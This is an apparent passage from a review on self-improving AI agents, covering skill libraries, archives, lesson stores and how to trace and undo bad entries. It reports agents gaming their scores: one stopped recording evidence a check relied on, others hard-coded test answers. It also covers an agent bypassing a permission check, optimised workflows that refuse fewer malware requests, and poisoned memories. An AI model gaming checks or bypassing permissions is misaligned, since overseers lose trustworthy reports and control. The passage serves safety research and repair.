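*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far improvements carry over to other tasks. Three methods each improved an agent on one text-based game at a time: ACE (which edits a playbook), AHE (which revises prompts, tools and the harness) and Hyperagents. Each method ran on six games, giving 18 combinations. The paper compared the agent's performance before and after this process on tasks increasingly unlike those it had practised.

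| Test | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it had already met, replayed later | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| New tasks, same game and difficulty | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Harder tasks, same game | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Another game that needs the same main ability | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The gains on new tasks are good evidence that these methods don't merely memorise. But an agent that has improved on one game improves on a related one only about half the time, and otherwise stays level or gets worse. The researchers tested only Hyperagents on games that need a different ability, and it improved in five of eight cases. Two of the six games had only five test tasks each, so some of the smaller changes are probably noise.

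On a farming game, Hyperagents ended with a higher score than AHE at the difficulty used for practice (1.179 against 1.080) but a lower score on harder tasks (0.942 against 1.069). An archive that ranked agents by their scores at the easier level would favour the agent that does worse on harder tasks.

In a combat game, agents that practised repeatedly on one fixed task did much worse on new tasks than agents that practised on varied ones, with final scores of 0.772 and 1.433. In another game, agents that practised on the fixed task did slightly better at the same difficulty but worse on harder tasks.

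### A perfect score for the wrong agent

An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement, which Zhang and colleagues call objective hacking. It happened when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote a tool call as ordinary text along with an invented result, such as a list of passing tests it had never run. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided this, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks, and ran the search for 150 iterations.

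One agent reached 1.67 without gaming the score. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several ways to remove invented results. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had stopped recording the evidence the automatic check relied on, although its instructions told it to leave that evidence alone.

The search ranked the second agent higher. Scoring it on more tasks would not have changed the order, because the trick works on any task. The researchers' description of the change to its code shows how the agent got its score.

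The scoring code was hidden from the agents while they modified themselves, because objective hacking was more frequent when they could see the code. Hiding it evidently reduces objective hacking but does not prevent it.

### A score that leaves out safety

A search can also do damage when its scores are accurate but omit something important. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, which builds a tree of workflows and scores them on a task to find a good one. A workflow is the sequence of steps in which a system calls its model. The researchers started with a single step that generates an answer, ran 20 iterations on short Python problems with Qwen2.5-72B, and picked the workflow that performed best.

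They then asked both workflows for malicious software, as in their memory experiment. The starting workflow refused 36.3% of requests and the optimised one refused 5.6%. The attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The new workflow generates three answers independently, and an ensemble step picks the final one. Nothing in it looks dangerous, but Shao and colleagues found that the ensemble step could favour the more detailed answer, which for a malicious request is often the more harmful one. In one case, it picked a program that communicated with an attacker's server instead of one that only printed messages.

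If each of the workflow's three attempts refused 36.3% of requests independently, and the ensemble step always chose an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only $0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$ of requests, close to the 5.6% measured. Attempts at the same request probably tend to agree, so the real effect of making three attempts should be smaller, and other parts of the workflow may also have lowered the refusal rate.

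### Remedies with measurements behind them

Scoring each agent on more tasks reduces the selection bias, but halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. For an agent with a 30% success rate, the standard error falls from 6.5 percentage points with 50 tasks to 3.2 with 200. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, testing one agent on 200 SWE-bench tasks would cost over $1,100.

Testing an agent on tasks that the search never uses takes fewer evaluations to measure how much it has really improved. Hu and Tang scored the first and current versions on 64 such items. This took a tenth as many evaluations as a loop with 16 items used for its candidates. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. Such a test corrects the reported gain, but it affects which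 agents become parents only if the search also uses it to choose them. Hyperagents partly does this on paper review and maths grading, where it chooses parents by their scores on separate validation tasks.

Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help in Hu and Tang's loops. One rule chose the best candidate on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, this rule ended 1.6 points behind accepting any apparent improvement, a difference within the margin of error. A conventional significance test did worse on the question task, by 7.4 and 12.3 points for the two models, because it rejected too many real improvements.

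Repeated scoring reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) scored the same untrained model twice on 200 maths problems, so any apparent change was noise. With one answer per problem, the model seemed to have learned six problems and lost nine. When they used 128 answers per problem and counted a change only if it crossed a set margin, the model seemed to have lost one problem and learned none.

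One control measurement isn't enough either. In another comparison, the unchanged model seemed to have become able to solve seven of 25 very hard problems. Each gain came from one correct answer in 128, so requiring two correct answers removed all seven. But across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, 5.8% of such problems still passed the stricter test. Developers of an archive could similarly score their starting agent several times to measure how much scores vary when the code stays the same, but this wouldn't show whether the tasks represent other work.

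There is less evidence on including safety among the selection criteria. Shao and colleagues only added a safety instruction to the ensemble step after the search, which lowered the attack success rate from 83.1% to 77.5% and raised refusals to 13.1%. Mao and colleagues did subtract a risk score when ranking skills in a skill library. Their system as a whole greatly reduced harm but also completed fewer tasks. A safety score could also be gamed, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on invented tool results, where the desired behaviour was itself the score and the top agent gamed it.

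### The false success in a lineage

Suppose an agent is told to make a failing test pass by any means. It hard-codes three answers and so passes 27 of 60 tasks instead of 24. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for selecting parents, those three false passes multiply the agent's weight by 1.4.

If a descendant drops the instruction and makes two real repairs, it passes 26 tasks and ranks below the agents that still hard-code, so the search favors those agents over the corrected one.

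Rescoring an agent tends to remove the effect of luck, but these three passes recur, so repeated scoring would make the inflated score look more reliable. Unused tasks would help only if their tests were better. If each unused task also shows a single expected value, the instruction raises the score there too, and the gain would look like a general improvement in a transfer test.

Hiding the expected price from the agent would stop this shortcut, because the agent could not copy 14.50 without seeing it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, though, the model that proposes changes to the agent reads the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues recognised that hard-coded solutions could enter an agent's code this way, but found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected logs and code changes by hand. A reviewer who looked only for suspicious values could miss an instruction to pass by any means, because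 it contains no answer.

Each entry in the archive keeps the score it had when it joined. If the developers added a hidden second parcel to the shipping test, the archived scores would not change until the software scored the agents on the branch again.

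## Combining stores, and tracing and undoing a bad entry

Rescoring an archive corrects only that archive. Many agents keep several stores and build entries in one from entries in another, so a single false success can end up in all of them. A developer who wants to remove it has to know how the stores connect.

### Practice that fills a skill library

The traffic-simulation agent in *SimSkill* learns in a loop that connects most of its stores. A curriculum agent reads the failed runs in episodic memory, the skill library and a set of pages with facts about the simulator, then proposes a task that would fill a gap. An action agent retrieves up to ten relevant skills and pages, writes scripts and runs them in the simulator. A critic agent checks the results and can send the work back up to twice. The software saves every attempt in episodic memory, and a final step updates the skills and pages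 if the agent learned anything reusable from the run.

A failed task can still produce useful knowledge. The curriculum agent once found nothing in memory on bike-sharing schemes and wrongly inferred that the simulator lacked the necessary features. The critic rejected all three attempts because each blamed a limitation that the simulator didn't have. The agent saved no skill, but it wrote a page on what the simulator supports and corrected two older pages.

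In about 80 hours, the agent's memory grew from 5 skills and 10 pages to 150 skills and 153 pages. The researchers then froze this memory and tested it with other models on 40 new tasks.

| Version | Tasks solved, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tasks solved, Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code alone | 34 | 13 |
| The agent's procedure with no memory | 34 | 16 |
| With pages | 35 | 19 |
| With skills | 37 | 20 |
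| With both | 38 | 23 |

Skills helped slightly more than pages, and their gains were additive. With DeepSeek, though, the whole memory added only four solved tasks, and a third model, GLM-5.2, solved one task fewer with the full system than with Claude Code alone. On 40 harder tasks, DeepSeek's gain was larger, from 19 solved to 27. Claude Opus 5 did most of the original learning, so these results partly reflect weaker models reusing a stronger model's work. They don't show how much the curriculum or the failed runs contributed.

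*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RATs, a system that writes programs to control a robot arm. Before anyone gives it a task, RATs spends 50 rounds on tasks it sets itself, favouring unfamiliar combinations of object and skill with an estimated success rate of about half. It saves reusable functions from successful programs as skills. After a failure, it saves a short lesson in a separate store, for example that the gripper closed above a thin tube because the program set it too high. Repeated failures can also lead a model to draft a new skill. After four failed attempts to lift a tissue box, for example, it drafted a function for centring the grip.

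On 60 new simulated tasks, a simpler agent succeeded 23.2% of the time with no learned skills, 24.7% with skills from randomly chosen practice, and 32.3% with skills from the practice that RATs chose. The full system, whose planner can also read the failure lessons, improved from 36.3% without practice to 44.3% with it. Practice added 9.1 points for the agent that received only the skills and 8.0 points for the full system, so this comparison doesn't show that the lessons helped on the new tasks, though they may have helped during practice.

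### Lessons that end up in the weights

Neither of these systems changes its model's weights. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) adds training. A model first explores an environment without a goal and writes tasks that its own steps would solve. The software then replays those steps to check that they work. The agent attempts each task four times, and a model turns the attempts into lessons, each with a note on when to use it. During training, half of the runs on a task have lessons in the prompt and half don't, and GRPO compares all the runs as one group.

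Before the gradient step, the software deletes the lesson from the prompt but keeps the run that the lesson shaped, so the model learns to behave as if it had read the lesson. This makes the training off-policy, because the model might rarely have produced that run without the lesson. The usual limit on the importance ratio would cut off much of the update, so the method raises the limit from 1.28 to 1.6 for runs that used a lesson and scored above their group's average.

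The table shows average success on two benchmarks of multi-step tool use.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Self-posed tasks | 36.1% | 52.3% |
| Self-posed tasks and lessons | 39.8% | 54.1% |
| Self-posed tasks and rewards for single steps | 41.3% | 56.4% |
| All three | 45.2% | 57.6% |

Most of the gain came from the self-posed tasks, and the lessons added 3.7 and 1.8 points. In a separate test on development tasks, lessons raised the larger model's result much more, from 57.2% to 65.0%. With the ordinary limit on the ratio, the lessons added nothing (56.7%).

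### A library with an archive of its own versions

*VisualEvolve* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a skill library with an archive. Its agent answers questions about images and starts with a single skill, for cropping. In each of 16 rounds, the agent works through 32 questions, and a model studies the mistakes and revises the library. The software then saves a snapshot of the whole library and scores it on a separate set of 200 validation questions, which stays the same throughout. The next round starts from the snapshot with the highest score.

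With Qwen3.5-Plus, average accuracy on separate test sets rose from 68.8% with the starting library to 77.6% with the final one. When each round continued from the latest library instead of the best, it reached only 72.2%, so more than half of the 8.8-point gain depended on being able to return to an earlier library.

The model that revises the library also receives a log of earlier changes with their scores, and summaries whose findings link to the relevant passages of the original runs. Removing the log lowered performance by 2.6 points, and removing the summaries lowered it by 4.6. A record of how the library changed can evidently help the agent learn, even if nobody needs it to repair the library.

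### How an error crosses from one store to another

In a system that combined all these stores, the shipping-cost run could affect most of them. A model could draw a lesson from the run and later turn it into a skill. The agent would then load the skill for tasks about tax and discounts, and a training algorithm would sample the runs from those tasks in a batch.

The error looks better confirmed at every step. The verifier accepted the run, so the lesson comes from a success. Under the rules in RATs, a skill becomes "verified" after three uses with a success rate of at least 50%, and is then listed for the planner ahead of newer skills. The special-case skill would get that label on its third pricing task. All of this support comes from tests that show the agent the expected price, so the system counts the same mistake as new evidence each time.

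Meanwhile, the evidence is lost, because neither the lesson nor the skill mentions the single parcel or its price. If the training software also deletes lessons from prompts, as AgentEvolver does, someone who reads the training data will find runs that hard-code prices for no visible reason.

SimSkill reports a case of unchecked material crossing between stores. The software often stopped when the action agent reported success, without calling the critic, so unevaluated runs could reach the step that writes skills and pages. The developers added explicit instructions to continue, but in pilot runs with a weaker model the workflow still sometimes stopped early. They suggest an external check that every required file exists.

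An entry can also gain authority as it moves. Chen and colleagues' safety survey describes AuthMem-Bench, which tests what happens when a memory system condenses a claim and drops who made it. The benchmark keeps the claim and the available tool the same and changes only the information about the source's authority. Agents then took actions that the source had no right to request. Stating the source in ordinary language reduced such actions but didn't eliminate them.

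Errors are hardest to trace once they reach a model's weights. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it and retains nothing, while the other saves it as a skill, scores well and uses it in many later tasks. A model trained on those tasks may inherit the habit. The paper also cites an experiment called Subliminal Learning, in which one model's traits passed to another through generated data that never mentioned them. Removing every suspicious passage from the training data might not stop a habit from being passed on.

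### Records for tracing an error

To trace an error back to its source and forward to the runs it may have affected, a developer needs each entry to list the runs it came from and each run to list the entries it read. SimSkill records much of this, since its pages cite their source runs and each run's record lists the skills and pages the agent used. RATs stores a skill's origin, its dependencies, and how often it was used and succeeded. The developer also needs old versions of entries, because a skill's instructions may have changed since a run loaded it.

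Gong and colleagues propose connecting these records in a graph, with an arrow from each item to whatever the system made from it. Suppose run 12 is the shipping-cost run. Lesson 5 came from run 12, skill 3 came from lesson 5, runs 40, 52 and 61 loaded skill 3, and version 7 of the model was trained on those three runs. Run 12 then has six known descendants, and the furthest is four arrows away. Every run that version 7 makes is also a descendant, including runs that don't involve prices, so after a weight update the graph can no longer narrow down where the damage is.

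The graph also shows only where an error could have spread. An agent may load a skill and ignore it, and two agents may hard-code a price because they share a model rather than because one learned it from the other. Gong and colleagues therefore want developers to test the descendants and to report those found unaffected separately from those never tested. The direct way to test whether a skill or lesson had an effect is to rerun the task without it.

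Without such records, people may repair the wrong part. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which the effects of a poisoned shared memory looked like a misaligned model. An operator who misread the fault might retrain the model and leave the poisoned memory in place. They also point out that a record of texts can be insufficient when several agents work together. An investigator would also need to know which agent was called by the program that coordinates them, and why. In one set of attacks, malicious web content steered this program, and harmful code ran in 58% to 90% of cases with agents based on GPT-4o. This could happen even when individual agents refused the harmful request.

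### What deleting an entry undoes

| Store | Deleting the entry stops | It leaves behind | Records needed for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory buffer | Further replay of the run | Updates already made to the weights | The runs in each batch, and saved copies of the weights |
| Episodic memory | Retrieval of the run | Later runs that copied it, and lessons drawn from it | The entries that each run retrieved |
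| Stored lessons | The advice appearing in prompts | The source runs, which can produce the lesson again | The source runs, and the tasks whose prompts included the lesson |
| Skill library | Loading of the skill | Work done with it, and other skills that call it | Versions, dependencies and uses |
| Task pool | Further practice on the task | What the agent learned from it, and difficulty estimates based on it | The version of the test behind each result |
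| Archive | Selection of that agent as a parent | Descendants that inherited its code | Parent links, code changes, and the version of the test behind each score |

Suspending an entry is often better than deleting it at once. RATs marks a skill as deprecated and hides it from its planner, without erasing it, once the skill has been used at least ten times with a success rate of 20% or less. A developer can then restore the entry if the suspicion proves wrong, or study it if the suspicion proves right. The pricing skill always passes, so this rule would not catch it and a person would have to suspend it.

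A lesson drawn from several runs usually needs rewriting if one of those runs turns out to be bad. For example, if a model based a lesson on eight runs and one was a false success, deleting the lesson also discards what the model learned from the other seven. A model can rewrite the lesson from those seven only if the system still has them. That may be impossible in a product that deletes old transcripts but keeps the notes, as Claude Code does. Gong and colleagues point to MemTX, a memory system designed for selective correction, which separates writing an entry from accepting it as true and records what depends on each entry. They also warn that deleting everything that depends on a bad entry can remove useful abilities.

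The developer can often recheck old runs without repeating them. If the software saved the code that each run produced, it can run a better test on all of that code. A test with a second parcel would expose every hard-coded repair of the shipping function. In a task pool, rechecking the runs also corrects the difficulty estimates.

### Going back to a snapshot

Restoring a snapshot taken before a bad entry removes that entry and everything added later, so it works even when nobody recorded which entries came from which. It also discards the good work done since the snapshot. In VisualEvolve, a round cost between $2.55 and $4.12 on average, depending on the model. If a bad skill entered in round 9 and a developer noticed after round 16, returning to round 8 and repeating the eight lost rounds would cost about $20 to $33. An agent that had learned from months of real users' requests couldn't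 repeat those months.

VisualEvolve automatically returns to an earlier snapshot, but only when that snapshot has a higher score. A library with a shortcut that passes the validation tests would become the snapshot the system returns to. To undo a false success like this, a developer has to know when the bad entry was added and choose a snapshot from before then.

Restoring the skill library also leaves the other stores unchanged. The lesson and the skill can come back as long as episodic memory still holds the shipping-cost run. The shop's own code doesn't change either, and the agent may later read one of its old special cases there and mistake it for the house style.

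### Retraining and unlearning

For weights, the equivalent of a snapshot is a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. To undo a bad run, the developer restores a checkpoint from before the first update that used it. As with any trajectory buffer, the developer then has to repeat the later training without the run or its descendants.

Unlearning tries to avoid this expense by adjusting the current weights to remove a behaviour or the influence of particular data. Chen and colleagues caution that a behaviour may disappear from ordinary tests but return when someone rephrases a request or trains the model further. Gong and colleagues add that such corrections can damage abilities the developer wants to keep. They also cite the Sleeper Agents experiments, in which hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into a model survived later safety training.

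Some developers store an update in an adapter, a small set of extra weights loaded alongside the main model. Removing the adapter undoes the update exactly, unless the developers have merged it into the main weights or trained further on runs made with it. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping a register of adapters and the data used to train each one, keeping the ability to return to earlier versions, and testing for leftover influence.

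### Evidence on recovery

Chen and colleagues separate three results that developers can confuse: blocking a harmful action, repairing the entry that caused it, and also repairing everything that descended from the entry. Blocking the action can leave the entry available for the next task. A repair has to cover every route by which the error could return, while an attacker needs only one that works.

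Their survey of 683 papers finds that the work concentrates on admitting entries, retrieving them and containing harm locally. There is little evidence on repairing entries derived from a bad one, or from agents that went on learning after a repair. One problem they list is SkillJack, an attack in which a skill survives the deletion of the record it came from. They also note that an unsafe entry can lie dormant until a matching task arrives, so a period without problems after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked.

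Among the four combined systems, VisualEvolve comes closest to a recovery experiment. In its comparison, repeatedly returning to the best snapshot gave a better final library. But the setbacks were ordinary drops in accuracy, and the researchers planted no known error whose descendants they could count. SimSkill's records list 54 maintenance passes, 60 skill revisions and 201 page revisions. One revision fixed a map-import script that failed for areas with negative longitudes, which are west of Greenwich. The agent found the fault only when a later task reused the script. SimSkill didn't test how the agent would have done without these repairs.

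Mao and colleagues found that harm fell sharply after their system repaired or removed unsafe skills, but they measured this when the library was no longer changing. Gong and colleagues argue that a recovery test should also let learning resume and check whether the failure comes back.

### Cleaning up after the shipping-cost run

Suppose a customer's complaint exposes the hard-coded prices. The developers should first stop the agent from learning, because each new task could create more descendants. They should then add several parcels to the shipping test, hide the expected prices, and run the new test on the saved code from every pricing run. The test can find shortcuts that the agent took without loading the skill, which the graph alone would not show.

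Next they suspend the lesson and the skill, mark the failed runs as failures, and have a model write new lessons from the repairs that passed. They return the model to version 6, the last version not trained on the affected runs, and remove version 7's runs from the training buffer. In the archive, they rescore the agents on the new test and check their instructions for any that encourage passing tests by any means. The special cases in the shop's functions need separate repairs.

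After that they can let the agent learn again, and test it every few rounds on parcels that appear in none of its stores. The model first found the shortcut without any stored help, so it may well find it again.
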